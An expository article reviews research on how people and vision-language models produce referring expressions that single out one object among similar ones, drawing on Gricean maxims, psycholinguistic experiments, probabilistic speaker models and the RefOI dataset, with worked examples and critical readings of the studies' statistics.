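# How people and vision-language models describe an object among similar ones

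## What does it take to single out one object among many?

A referring expression is a phrase, such as "the man in the red hat" or "the book on the table", meant to let a listener pick out one particular object. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied how speakers construct these phrases. *Computational Generation of Referring Expressions*, a 2012 survey by Krahmer and van Deemter, traces the computational work back to Terry Winograd's 1972 program SHRDLU, which contained a simple procedure for naming objects. Today the speaker may be a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, and researchers can compare its descriptions with those that people give for the same object.

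The task is easiest to understand as a game for two players, such as the online one that Kazemzadeh, Ordonez and colleagues built in *ReferItGame* (2014). One player, the speaker, sees a photograph with one object outlined in red and types a phrase for it, such as "man in red shirt on horse". The other, the listener, sees the same photograph without the outline, reads the phrase and clicks on an object. Both score if the click lands on the outlined object. A model can take either role. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), a model composes the phrase, and the listener is either a person, who hears it through speech synthesis, or a second model, which returns a box around its guess.

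The target is the object that the speaker must identify. A distractor is any other object in the scene that a listener could mistake for the target. To distinguish the target from a distractor, the speaker can use an attribute term or a location term. An attribute term is a word for a property of the object itself (colour, size, shape, material), and a location term is a word for where the object is.

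Location terms can give an object's position in the image, its place in a sequence, or its relation to a landmark, which is another object mentioned to help locate the target. *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from people that include all three. One person described a cupcake on a tray by its position in the image, as "the upper left yellow cake". For a taxi in a busy street, one person wrote "the second yellow car from the left", which gives its place in a sequence, and another wrote "the taxi nearest to the purple bus", which uses the bus as a landmark. The first two answers also contain the attribute term "yellow", so a single phrase can combine location and attribute terms.

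Researchers define "relative" location differently. Kazemzadeh and colleagues use the term for a relation to another object, as in "the car to the left of the tree". *RefBench-PRO* (2025), a test of how well models understand referring expressions, counts a unique place within a group, such as the leftmost, as a relative position. It classes "second from the left" separately, as an ordinal position. Two studies that report a share of "relative" descriptions may therefore have counted different phrases.

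### Five mugs on a shelf

Suppose five mugs stand in a row on a shelf, and the speaker has to single out mug D.

| Mug | Colour | Size | Place from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | white | small | first |
| B | blue | large | second |
| C | red | small | third |
| D | blue | small | fourth |
| E | white | large | fifth |

"The blue mug" fits both the target, D, and another mug, B. A description that fits the target and at least one distractor is called an ambiguous description. "The small mug" is more ambiguous because it fits A, C and D. "The small blue mug" fits only D.

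Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, stated the test exactly. Let $r$ be the target and $L$ the set of properties that the speaker mentions. Then $L$ distinguishes $r$ if every property in $L$ is true of $r$ and, for every distractor $c$, at least one property in $L$ is false of $c$. That property "rules out" $c$. On the shelf, "blue" rules out A, C and E, and "small" rules out B and E, so together they rule out all four distractors. "Fourth from the left" rules out all four by itself.

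Everything on the shelf is a mug, so the noun "mug" doesn't help single one out. That leaves three useful properties, which can be used alone or together in seven ways.

| Description | Mugs it fits | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| the blue mug | B, D | ambiguous |
| the small mug | A, C, D | ambiguous |
| the small blue mug | D | minimal |
| the fourth mug from the left | D | minimal |
| the blue mug, fourth from the left | D | overspecified |
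| the small mug, fourth from the left | D | overspecified |
| the small blue mug, fourth from the left | D | overspecified |

A description is minimal if dropping any of its properties would make it fit a distractor too. Overspecification means giving more information than the listener needs to single out the target. A mild case is "the blue mug, fourth from the left", where "blue" excludes three mugs that the location already excludes, though it might help a listener who miscounts. A pure case is "the small blue mug with a handle" when every mug has a handle, because mentioning the handle excludes nothing. People often overspecify, so a surplus word alone does not show that a machine produced the description.

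Location terms can fail too. "The mug next to the red one" fits both B and D, because both stand next to C, the red mug. The speaker would have to say "just to the right of the red one".

Which of the two minimal descriptions is shorter depends on whether we count properties or words. "The fourth mug from the left" uses one property and six words, while "the small blue mug" uses two properties and four words. If the target is mug C, "the red mug" and "the middle mug" both correctly identify it, and each uses one property and three words, so neither correctness nor brevity determines which one a speaker will use.

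### Grice's maxims

The usual standard for a good referring expression comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated talk as a cooperative effort and sorted what speakers expect of one another into four groups of maxims. Dale and Reiter spelled out what each amounts to when the only aim is to identify an object:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. The description should let the listener find the target and stop there.
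- Quality: try to say what is true. The description must be accurate of the target.
- Relation: be relevant. A property that rules out no distractor should stay out.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. The description should be short whenever possible.

Under Grice's maxim of Quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Grice compared this to helping someone mend a car. If the mechanic needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, rather than two or six. When only one of several blue mugs is small, "the blue mug" gives too little information to identify it, and "the small blue mug, fourth from the left" gives more than the listener needs.

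Grice was less sure that giving too much information is a fault. He allowed that it might only waste time, although it can also mislead a hearer into looking for a reason behind the extra detail. Dale and Reiter give the example of a speaker who says "Sit by the brown wooden table" in a room with only one table. The hearer finds the table but may wonder why its colour matters. Grice also remarked that people judge long-windedness less harshly than falsehood. This matters when scoring speakers, because an ambiguous description can send listeners to the wrong object, whereas an overspecified one usually delays them by a few seconds.

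The failures don't match the maxims neatly, though the choice of maxim doesn't affect how many listeners pick the wrong object. Ma and colleagues classify ambiguous descriptions under Quality and Manner. On Dale and Reiter's reading, they belong under Quantity. That seems the better fit, because "the blue mug" is true of mug D and is clear English, but gives too little information.

### What the maxims leave open

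The four maxims don't favor "the red mug" over "the middle mug". People have the same choice when they describe objects in real photographs. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) includes a picture of three spotted giraffes, where "the spotted giraffe" would not single one out. Two other phrases would, and players used both. Those who could use any words wrote "giraffe on left", and those who couldn't use location words wrote "giraffe with lowered head".

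Krahmer and van Deemter argue that the shortest description that singles out an object is not necessarily what speakers produce or what helps hearers most. Finding it can also take a lot of computation. A procedure that tries each property alone, then every pair, and so on must check up to 175 combinations when the answer needs three properties out of ten, and over two million when it needs five out of fifty. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the number of properties grows.

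Dale and Reiter proposed the Incremental Algorithm, which requires less computation. It goes through the attributes in a fixed order of preference, keeps each one that rules out at least one remaining distractor, and stops when no distractors remain. For mug D, with the order colour, size, place, "blue" rules out every distractor except B, and "small" rules out B, so the result is "the small blue mug". If place comes first instead, the algorithm stops after one step with "the fourth mug from the left".

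A person and a VLM might both describe the target correctly but choose different words because each follows its own order. Or their words might differ because one of them isn't checking the distractors at all. Word choice alone can't distinguish these cases, so a comparison also has to record whether listeners find the target.

Dale and Reiter's third condition is that the hearer must know, or easily perceive, that the description fits only the target. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Douglas Appelt, in which a passenger tells a stranger on the bus to get off one stop before she does. The description is accurate and unique, but of little use to a stranger who doesn't know where she gets off. *Generating Easy-to-Understand Referring Expressions for Target Identifications* (Tanaka, Itamochi and colleagues, 2018) adds speed to the standard, because earlier work had treated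 all correct descriptions as equally good even though listeners find some targets faster than others.

Unlike most attribute terms, location terms also depend on where the listener stands. Someone on the far side of an open shelf would count "third from the left" from the wrong end. In the photograph game, the speaker and listener share the same fixed view, so "left" and "top" are safer than they would be in a kitchen, where the two may stand in different places.

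### Describing, finding and captioning

Producing a referring expression, a description that singles out an object, is a separate task from understanding one, which means finding the object described. Skill at finding objects does not guarantee skill at describing them, and even finding gets harder when the distractors resemble the target. In tests of understanding reported in *ReferFlow* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter version of the VLM Qwen3.5 scored 92.5 on RefCOCO, a long-established set of human referring expressions for photographs, and 66.7 on Ref-Adv, a benchmark with visually similar distractors.

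Captioning a region of an image and producing a referring expression both start with an image and a marked region. A caption only has to be true of the region, while a referring expression must also distinguish the object from others in the image. For the taxi in the busy street, the model CogVLM-Grounding answered "A yellow taxi cab", which is an acceptable caption but fails as a referring expression because the street holds several yellow taxis.

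Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, put the difference into probabilities. Write $S$ for the sentence, $R$ for the region and $I$ for the image. A captioner looks for a sentence with a high $p(S \mid R, I)$, a likely thing to say about this region. A listener needs the reverse, the probability of the region given the sentence. If all regions are equally likely targets beforehand, that is

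$$p(R \mid S, I) = \frac{p(S \mid R, I)}{\sum_{R'} p(S \mid R', I)}$$

where the sum runs over every candidate region, the target included. Suppose that speakers call mug D "the blue mug" with probability 0.3, and mug B likewise, and never use the phrase for the other three. The listener's chance of being right is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3), or one half. Suppose they say "the small blue mug" with probability only 0.1 for D, and never for any other mug. The chance is then 0.1 / 0.1, which is certainty. The phrase that is less likely as a caption is the better reference.

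Mao and colleagues also preferred the referring task for a practical reason. An image has so many valid captions that it is hard to call one better than another, while a referring expression can be judged by whether it leads a listener to the object. Ma and colleagues complain that evaluations of VLMs have since lost this advantage by scoring referring expressions as though they were region captions.

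### Marking the target for a model

A VLM takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text. Its input has to indicate which object to describe. Ma and colleagues drew a thin red box on the image and told most of their models to describe the object in the box so that another person could find it. *GREx* (2026) instead laid a transparent orange mask over the object. Some models, such as CogVLM-Grounding, need no mark on the image because they take the region as a separate input, encoded in special tokens.

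The box that marks the target object can itself cause errors. When asked about the boxed taxi, the model LLaVA-7B described a purple double-decker bus. It misidentified which object the box indicated, so a better choice between colour and position would not have fixed the error. The larger LLaVA-13B did describe the boxed cupcake, but added that it was in the top left corner of the box, even though the listener cannot see the box.

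## How do people describe an object in a crowded scene?

Most early experiments on human reference used only a handful of objects, far fewer than a street or kitchen holds, so a speaker could compare the target with every distractor before saying anything. What people said in these experiments depended only weakly on how the scene looked. In *Where's Wally*, Clarke, Elsner and Rohde (2013) suspected that the displays were too simple to show an effect. They turned to the *Where's Wally?* picture books (*Where's Waldo?* in the United States), in which children search for one character among crowds of similar-looking people.

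### Directions through a crowd

Clarke and colleagues took 28 scenes from the books and chose 16 people in each as targets. They recruited 155 participants online and kept the answers of 152. Each participant first did two practice searches, one using a helpful description and the other an ambiguous one. This showed them what a useful description looks like without giving them a rule. They then saw each scene once, with a box around one person, and typed a description of that person. This produced 4,256 descriptions. The main analysis covers 1,672 of them, from the 11 scenes the team had finished annotating.

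The descriptions ranged from 1 to 104 words. Short ones mostly described only the target, and as descriptions got longer, a larger share of their words was about landmarks. One participant placed a man "just to the left of the burning hut". Another located a woman on a crowded beach by directing the reader to a red and white umbrella, then to a beach ball, and then down and to the left.

People gave longer descriptions of smaller targets. When a target was small or had low visual salience, meaning it stood out little from its surroundings, they mentioned more landmarks and used a smaller share of their words to describe the target itself. So people dealt with a hard-to-find target mainly by giving directions to it. They favoured landmarks that were large, salient and close to the target, and landmark size mattered more in cluttered scenes. On the beach, most of the other bathers would have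 been poor landmarks, since a reader would find them no more easily than the target.

The evidence that clutter affects descriptions is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Across all 28 scenes, the typical length of a description rose with a computed measure of clutter (a correlation of 0.45). After controlling for the target's size and salience, the effect on word count was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08), and there was no effect on the number of landmarks. That analysis included only 11 scenes, each with a single clutter score. A real effect of clutter seems likely, but the evidence for an effect of target size is stronger.

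A unique description may not be enough for a hearer to find the target quickly. Nobody else on the page has Wally's combination of hat and striped shirt, so a description of his clothes fits only him, but readers still spend minutes looking for him. Dale and Reiter's condition that the hearer must easily perceive the match matters more here than their test of whether a description rules out every distractor.

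These drawings are an extreme case, because the artist made them hard to search. But Clarke and colleagues argue that ordinary scenes are closer to these drawings than to a display of three shapes. When 24 people listed from memory what they had seen in photographs, their combined lists had a median of 26 objects per picture. The study's *Corrigendum* (Clarke, Elsner and Rohde, 2024) removed two figures because the licence for the Wally drawings had expired, and moved the annotated examples into the text. The data and conclusions did not change.

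### Speaking before the search is over

A person describing one bather among hundreds cannot have checked all the others first. In *Visual complexity and its effects on referring expression generation*, Elsner, Clarke and Rohde (2017) measured how long people look before they speak. Eighteen students at the University of Edinburgh each described targets aloud in 120 grids of coloured squares and circles while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each grid held about 25 to 121 shapes.

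In some grids, the target was the only circle among squares or the only square among circles, so naming its shape was enough. In others, at least one distractor had the same shape, colour and size as the target, so the speaker had to say where the target was. The table gives the share of the 2,046 descriptions that contained each kind of location term.

| Location term | Identical distractor present | Target unique in shape |
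|---|---|---|
| Part of the scene ("at the upper left") | 60% | 39% |
| Row or column ("the fourth row from the bottom") | 39% | 15% |
| Landmark ("above the red circle") | 40% | 19% |

People used more location terms when they needed them, but they also used many when "the circle" would have been enough. Elsner and colleagues suggest that speakers do this because saying "top left" saves them from checking the bottom right for a second circle. The location is therefore a sensible precaution for a speaker who has looked at only part of the grid, even though someone who knew where everything was wouldn't need it.

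Speakers looked at only part of the scene. They began to talk after 2.1 seconds on average, enough time for about six eye fixations. Larger grids and identical distractors delayed them. Complexity could also help. When a few shapes were larger, brighter or oddly coloured, speakers used them as landmarks more often. The delay from an identical distractor tended to be longest in uniform grids, where nothing stood out, but this trend was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

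Speakers who look at only part of the scene can give ambiguous descriptions. In the harder condition, the target had an identical distractor. Of the 853 descriptions in this condition, 177 (21%) gave no location, so that "the blue circle" fitted several circles. Speakers started these descriptions sooner than the adequate ones, after 2.03 seconds instead of 2.46, which suggests that they had often missed the distractor. Three of the 18 speakers produced two thirds of the ambiguous descriptions. The speakers also had to imagine a listener, though they were adults who had been instructed to let another person pick out the object.

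### Location terms that nobody needed

Computer scientists who wrote programs to produce referring expressions had mostly assumed that people mention a landmark only as a last resort, since it means describing a second object. *The Use of Spatial Relations in Referring Expression Generation* (Viethen and Dale, 2008) tested that assumption with simple scenes of three objects, all cubes or spheres. The target sat on top of another object or directly in front of it, but the target's shape, colour and size were always enough to identify it. Each participant completed the sentence "Please, pick up the ..." for ten scenes.

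Of the 630 descriptions that Viethen and Dale analysed, 231 (36.6%) used a spatial relation that the listener didn't need. Of the 63 participants, 23 never used a relation and 11 always did. A program that uses relations only when the listener needs them therefore behaves like only about a third of the participants.

The other 29 participants mixed the two habits and used fewer relations as they went on. Their descriptions contained a relation 62.1% of the time in the first two scenes, compared with 41.7% across all ten. Half of the participants reported a learning effect like this. They seem to have noticed that location was never necessary and stopped mentioning it. An experiment with many similar trials may therefore underestimate how readily people mention location when they first see a scene.

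Participants used relations most often when the landmark was large and easy to tell from the other two objects, which agrees with what people did in the Wally pictures. They also used "on top of" more often than "in front of", though the order of the scenes may partly explain this.

These rates exclude eight participants who consistently gave too little information, because Viethen and Dale thought those participants had misunderstood the task. The 36.6% is therefore a fair measure of unnecessary location terms among people who were trying to be clear, but we can't tell from the data how often people leave a description ambiguous.

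### Which objects count as distractors?

Speakers who do not inspect a whole scene must leave some objects out of the comparison. In *The impact of bottom-up and top-down saliency cues on reference production*, Koolen, Krahmer and Swerts (2013) tried to find out which ones. They showed 43 Dutch-speaking students realistic pictures of kitchen tables and office desks. A typical scene had two plates of the same colour but different sizes, and one object of another kind and colour. "The large plate" was enough to identify the target, so the researchers treated any mention of colour as redundant and used it as a sign of which objects the speaker was considering.

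Speakers mentioned the colour of the target plate 39% of the time, whether a differently coloured object stood beside it or in the far corner. If people compared the target only with its neighbours, they should have mentioned colour more often when that object was close. Clutter raised the rate from 35% to 43% when a newspaper, a bag of bread and other breakfast things were added to the table. The rate was 36% when speakers were asked for "this plate" and 42% when they were asked for "this object", but that difference was not reliable across speakers.

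Koolen and colleagues infer that in a cluttered scene people stop working out which properties they need to mention and instead follow a rule of thumb, such as always mentioning colour. The result for distance deserves less weight, because the speakers knew that the listener had separate pictures of the objects and couldn't use the distance between objects on the table. The researchers designed the task this way to keep speakers from using phrases like "the plate in the left corner". Much of what psychologists know about unnecessary colour words comes from similar tasks, in which location terms were useless.

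### Why colour more than size

People add unnecessary colour words far more often than unnecessary size words. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier experiment in which speakers added a colour word in 79% of cases where size was enough to identify the object, but a size word in only 7% of cases where colour was enough. Similarly, in the grids of Elsner and colleagues, when shape alone identified the target, 85% of descriptions contained a colour word and 12% a size word, though the targets never differed much in size.

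One explanation is that some properties take less effort to judge than others. A speaker can see that a cup is blue by looking at it alone, but has to look at other cups to know whether it is small. In 1989 the psychologist Pechmann proposed that people start talking before they have finished looking, so they first mention what they already know. As evidence he pointed to phrases in an unusual order, such as "the red big one", where the speaker seems to have thought of the size word late.

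In *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, Rubio-Fernández (2016) proposed another explanation, that speakers often add a colour word because a contrast in the scene makes it useful for helping the listener find the object. If so, people should use fewer redundant colour words when colour offers no contrast. Elsner and colleagues report that her speakers did use fewer redundant adjectives when everything on display had the same colour.

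People are also more likely to mention an object's colour when that colour is unusual for the object. Degen and colleagues describe earlier findings that, when no other banana is in sight, people never call a yellow banana "the yellow banana", sometimes call a brown one "the brown banana", and nearly always mention the colour of a blue one. A fixed habit of naming colours would not produce this pattern.

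### A model in which the extra word pays

Degen and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a rational speaker overspecifies. It belongs to the Rational Speech Act framework, which treats a speaker as someone who weighs how well a phrase will inform a listener against the effort of saying it. The model begins with a simple listener. Let $u$ be the phrase, $r$ an object, and $m(u,r)$ a number for how well the phrase fits the object. The listener's probability of choosing $r$ is

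$$L(r \mid u) = \frac{m(u,r)}{\sum_{r'} m(u,r')}$$

where the sum runs over all the objects in view. It is the same kind of division that Mao and colleagues used to turn a captioner into a listener. The speaker then chooses a phrase with probability

$$S(u \mid r) \propto \exp\bigl(\alpha\,[\log L(r \mid u) - \mathrm{cost}(u)]\bigr)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strictly the speaker prefers the better phrase. At zero the choice is random, and at high values the best phrase nearly always wins. (Degen and colleagues give information and cost a separate weight each, which is equivalent.)

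In earlier versions of the framework, a word was either true of an object ($m = 1$) or false of it ($m = 0$). Suppose a speaker wants to pick out a small blue mug beside a big blue one and a big red one. "Small" already tells the listener for certain which mug is meant, so adding "blue" can't help, and any penalty for the extra word makes the longer phrase worse. The speaker in the model therefore has no reason to overspecify.

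Degen and colleagues let $m$, the degree to which a word fits an object, take values between 0 and 1. Suppose that $m$ is 0.8 for a size word and an object of the right size, and 0.2 for an object of the wrong size, because people disagree about what counts as small. Colour words are more reliable, so their values are 0.99 for the right colour and 0.01 for the wrong one. The value for a phrase with two adjectives is the product of the two adjectives' values.

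| Mug | "small" | "small blue" |
|---|---|---|
| small blue (target) | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 |
| big blue | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 |
| big red | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 |
| Listener's chance of choosing the target | 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67 | 0.792 / 0.992 = 0.80 |

The word "blue" helps because it almost rules out the big red mug, which a listener with a different idea of "small" might have picked. It doesn't help distinguish the target from the big blue mug.

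If the distractors are instead a big red mug and a small red mug, colour alone identifies the target. A listener who hears "blue" picks the target with probability 0.99 / 1.01, or 0.98. Saying "small blue" raises this only slightly, to 0.792 / 0.802, or 0.99.

With $\alpha$ at 20 and a cost of 0.1 per word, values picked only for illustration, a speaker choosing between the two phrases will add the unneeded colour word about 83% of the time in the first case and the unneeded size word about 14% of the time in the second. People's tendency to add unneeded colour words more often than unneeded size words follows from a difference in how far listeners can rely on the two kinds of word.

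The published paper prints different listener probabilities for the first case, 0.48 for "small" and 0.50 for "small blue". Exponentiating the values of $m$ before dividing gives these figures, but the paper's equation for the listener doesn't include that step. The colour word helps under either calculation. In a case like the second, adding the size word lowers the printed probability from 0.57 to 0.52, so the speaker would leave it out even if words took no effort. Under the paper's equation, the size word helps slightly, and the speaker leaves it out only because words take effort. This difference bears on the paper's claim that the data give no reason to assume any penalty for words.

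Degen and colleagues also tested the model against people's descriptions, using an online game like that of Kazemzadeh and colleagues but with only three to five objects. The two players saw the objects in different orders and were told that words like "left" would be useless. In 2,076 descriptions, speakers again added colour more often than size. They added it most often when most of the distractors differed from the target in colour, which is when the word rules out the most objects. The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the average rates in each condition, and the reliabilities that best fitted the data were 0.88 for colour and 0.79 for size. The researchers fitted the model's five free parameters to these same descriptions, so the correlation shows that the model can reproduce the human pattern but is weaker evidence of how well it would predict a new one.

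The model is also consistent with the banana results. If "banana" is a poor fit for a blue one, adding the colour word makes the description fit better. In a worked example with invented values, the model produced a colour word 5% of the time for a yellow banana, 71% for a brown one and 96% for a blue one. The breakfast-table result also has a second explanation under the model. Speakers who named the plate's colour may have been informative rather than lazy, because none of the clutter objects shared that colour and naming it would have ruled them out.

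### Guiding the listener's eyes

The speaker in this model considers how sure the listener is at the end of the phrase, but not how long the listener takes to find the object. In *The social basis of referential communication*, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernández (2022) propose that speakers choose words that will help listeners find the object while they are still hearing the phrase. Their earlier abstract, *A computational model of reference production based on listener visual-search costs* (2021), contrasts this with the usual idea of efficiency, in which speakers save their own effort. They argue that the usual idea explains neither why people use redundant colour words nor why the habit varies between languages.

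Differences between languages are the best reason to consider timing. In English the colour comes first, so a listener who hears "the blue ..." can start looking for blue things before the noun arrives. In Spanish the colour comes second, as in "taza azul" (literally "cup blue"), so the listener is already looking at cups when they hear it. Rubio-Fernández found that English speakers used more redundant colour words than Spanish speakers. The equations above give both word orders the same score, so they can't predict this difference without an account of timing. Rubio-Fernández, Mollica and Jara-Ettinger developed this idea about timing into their "incremental efficiency hypothesis" in *Speakers and listeners exploit word order for communicative efficiency*. The model in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* is also motivated by an interest in where listeners look.

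In *Contrast perception as a visual heuristic in the formulation of referential expressions*, Long, Moore and colleagues (2021) proposed that speakers who notice a strong contrast in a scene tend to say the matching adjective. This takes little effort and helps the listener, who sees the same contrast. If they are right, speakers could follow the rule of thumb that Koolen and colleagues inferred and still help the listener, so counting colour words cannot show which of the two explains their use.

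People might mention colour often only because colours are usually easy to tell apart. This is hard to check with everyday objects, since a researcher can't easily make a difference in colour exactly as visible as a difference in material. Giles, Rubio-Fernández and Mollica (2025), in *Perceptual discriminability drives overinformative reference, but colour information is special*, used methods from psychophysics, the study of how physical differences relate to perceived ones, to control how easily people could tell colours and materials apart when describing objects. Speakers tended to add whichever attribute was easy to discriminate, as the visual-search account predicts, but they also favoured colour more than its visibility could explain. So speakers have some preference for colour itself, of the kind that Dale and Reiter's Incremental Algorithm builds in by trying attributes in a fixed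 order.

In *Giving Good Directions*, Clarke, Elsner and Rohde (2015) used the Wally pictures again to test whether the order speakers prefer helps listeners. They first showed that the original participants tended to mention large, salient landmarks before the target and less visible ones after it. Then 32 new participants listened to recorded descriptions and searched for the person. When the landmark was easier to find than the target, the median search time was 4.7 seconds if the landmark was named first and 5.3 seconds if it was named last. When the target was easier to find, the median was 4.3 seconds if the target was named first and 4.9 seconds if it was named last. The order speakers prefer seems to save listeners about half a second, although the difference was only marginally significant when the landmark was easier to find.

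The landmarks did not save listeners any time. Even for the harder targets, listeners took a median of 4.2 seconds with no landmark, half a second less than with the best description that included one, and they were no more accurate with a landmark. Part of the gap is the time the extra words take, since the recordings with a landmark ran more than a second longer. Every recording also opened with a phrase such as "at the upper right", which had already narrowed the search, so a landmark might help more when a listener has to search the whole page. The test therefore supports the order in which people describe an object, but leaves open whether every detail they include is useful.

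*Referential Production Across the Adult Lifespan* found that adults also overspecify at high rates when they describe everyday objects in virtual reality rather than in flat pictures. The rate was only modestly higher in middle and older age.

People's descriptions are thus a reasonable standard for efficient reference, but a poor one for brevity. An added "yellow" or "upper left" can make the target easier to find even when the listener could identify it without those words. A high redundancy rate in RefOI, a 2025 dataset for comparing people with models, therefore does not necessarily mean that the descriptions are inefficient.

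## How were human and model descriptions collected for comparison?

For a fair comparison, people and models have to describe the same objects, and the models should not have trained on the test material. The second condition is hard to meet with RefCOCO and its relatives, the best-known collections of human descriptions, because they all use photographs from Microsoft COCO, a set of labelled everyday images on which developers commonly train VLMs. RefCOCO's test photographs also overlap with COCO's training photographs. Ma and colleagues therefore built RefOI from a different collection, Open Images, and had people write and speak new descriptions.

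### Choosing the objects

COCO labels 80 classes of object. Ma and colleagues matched these to classes in Open Images, then looked for other classes unlike any of them. They turned each class name into a list of numbers representing its meaning, dropped the names close to a COCO class, and grouped the rest to choose classes that also differed from one another. They chose 25 COCO classes and 25 others, which include dolphins, lemons and cocktails. A model that learned mostly from COCO might do worse on the 25 classes from outside it.

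Each class has about 30 images. In 10 of them the target is the only object of its class, and the other 20 are same-class images, which show the target with at least one other object of its class. After Ma and colleagues removed poor or potentially harmful pictures, 1,485 remained, 744 with a COCO target and 741 without. Their published percentages work out to 993 same-class images and 492 others. In those 492, a class name such as "the dolphin" is enough to identify the target, so only about two thirds of the dataset tests whether a speaker can tell similar objects apart.

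Giving every class the same number of images corrects a bias toward people in the older collections. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* reports that about half of the objects described in the RefCOCO datasets are people. The ways speakers describe people, such as naming their clothes, may not apply to other objects, such as muffins.

Open Images consists of public photographs from Flickr, so a model trained on images from the web may have seen some of them, but it can't have seen the human descriptions, which were new. The labels contain a few mistakes. One target labelled as a muffin is an empty compartment in a box of sweets, which one writer described as "the second emptied grid from right".

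### What the people and models were told

Four trained annotators viewed photographs, each with a box around one target object, and typed or spoke a description of the target. Software transcribed the speech. The annotators were told to be precise enough that someone else could identify the object using the description and the original photograph. Each target received three written and two spoken descriptions, for a total of 7,425.

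Ma and colleagues compared these with the output of eight models from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

| Model | Parameters | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (three sizes) | 7, 13 and 34 billion | trained to follow instructions about images |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 7 billion | trained to follow instructions about images |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | 8 billion | the same, plus reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers |
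| GLaMM | 7 billion | trained to link phrases to image regions |
| CogVLM-Grounding | 17 billion | trained to link phrases to image regions |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | OpenAI's closed model |

In two of the three examples that Ma and colleagues print, GLaMM returned a placeholder for an image region instead of a description. Its very low scores mostly reflect a failure to do the task, so they are weak evidence of how it would word a description.

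Each model described every target under two kinds of instruction, "default" and "brief". Ma and colleagues wrote ten versions of each and picked one at random each time. A typical default version asked for a description of the boxed object so that another person "can find that one specific object". A typical brief version began "Give a brief but unambiguous description". They also tried two longer instructions on GPT-4o alone, one that added "Think step by step" and one that explained Grice's maxims.

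The default instruction is closer to what the people were told, since nobody appears to have asked them to be brief. However, one of its ten versions told the model to explain "the features of the object" that make it stand out. That wording encourages attribute terms, and about a tenth of the default answers were given in response to it. The brief versions contain nothing similar, so if a model names features just as often under those, that wording isn't the cause. The people were also told that the reader would have the original photograph, whereas the models had to infer that the reader wouldn't see the red box.

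### The listening test

To test whether a description worked, Ma and colleagues showed a listener the description and the photograph without the box. The listener could click on an object, report that several objects matched, or report that none did. A click counted as correct if it landed within the target's outline. When a description singled out the target, annotators also marked the words that helped them find it, and Ma and colleagues counted the rest as irrelevant.

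This test is stricter than the guessing game of Kazemzadeh and colleagues because listeners can report several matches, whereas in the game they had to click somewhere. For one of RefOI's pictures of two dolphins, two of the three written descriptions are just "the dolphin". A listener forced to guess would be right about half the time, and the game would count those correct guesses as successes. In RefOI, a listener who notices the ambiguity can report it, and the description fails. Listeners can still guess, though, so some ambiguous descriptions may have passed.

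After each click, the interface showed listeners how far the click was from the target. Listeners could therefore learn from their mistakes, and those who saw many descriptions from one source might have become better at interpreting them.

The published percentages also suggest that listeners judged only one written and one spoken description per target, although the dataset contains five. The written results, for example, correspond to exactly 1,326 successes out of 1,485. With a single judgement per target, a failure caused by a bad description can't be distinguished from one caused by a careless listener. Listeners' mistakes probably caused some of the human failures, and must have caused some of the models' failures too.

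### Speaking and writing

Ma and colleagues collected speech because people mostly refer to things aloud. Speakers have to put a phrase together on the spot, without a writer's chance to plan and revise it. Written descriptions in RefOI contained slightly fewer irrelevant words than spoken ones, but listeners identified the target from them slightly less often, although one might expect planning and revision to make them more reliable.

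| Result for human descriptions | Spoken | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Listener found the target | 92.20% | 89.29% |
| Listener clicked on the wrong place | 6.93% | 7.68% |
| Listener reported several matches | 0.74% | 2.36% |
| Listener found no match | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| Irrelevant words in successful descriptions | 9.15% | 7.29% |

More than half of the 2.9-point gap in accuracy comes from written descriptions that fitted several objects. One hasty writer could account for the whole gap, because the judgements concern the work of four people and so are not independent. If they were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, since its standard error would be about 1.1 points.

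Examples on the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, suggest that the spoken descriptions may be longer because of the individual annotators rather than because they were spoken. The page shows all five descriptions for 20 same-class images of dolphins and 20 of muffins. On average, the written descriptions have about 4.4 words and the spoken ones about 6.6. The two spoken descriptions differ even more from each other. The first listed averages about 5 words and the second about 8, often because the second opens with "this is the" or adds another sentence. If each place in the list belongs to one annotator, as the style suggests, then only one of the two speakers used many more words than the writers.

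The spoken and written descriptions are also not fully separate samples. There were four annotators and five descriptions per target, so for every target, at least one annotator must have given two or more descriptions. For one lemon, a written and a spoken description are both "the closest yellow cake". Two people are unlikely to have made the same odd mistake independently, so it looks as though one annotator both typed and said the phrase. If the annotator typed it first, the spoken description was not very spontaneous.

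Earlier experiments had compared written and spoken descriptions directly. Koolen, Gatt and colleagues (2009), in *Need I say more?*, found that the two differed in number of words but not in redundancy. Koolen, Gatt and colleagues (2011) gave a full account in *Factors causing overspecification in definite descriptions*. Koolen and Krahmer (2010), in *The D-TUNA Corpus*, released written and spoken Dutch descriptions, all addressed to a listener, so that others could study the effect of the medium.

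A longer description isn't necessarily more redundant, because redundancy in these experiments means extra information, not extra words. For one RefOI dolphin, an annotator wrote "right dolphin" (two words), while a spoken description was "this is the dolphin that is in the right half of the image" (thirteen words). Both give the listener only the dolphin's location. RefOI's measure of irrelevance counts words, so such padding raises the spoken figure even when it adds no information. That could easily explain the gap between the spoken and written figures (9.15% and 7.29%), which is about one word in fifty.

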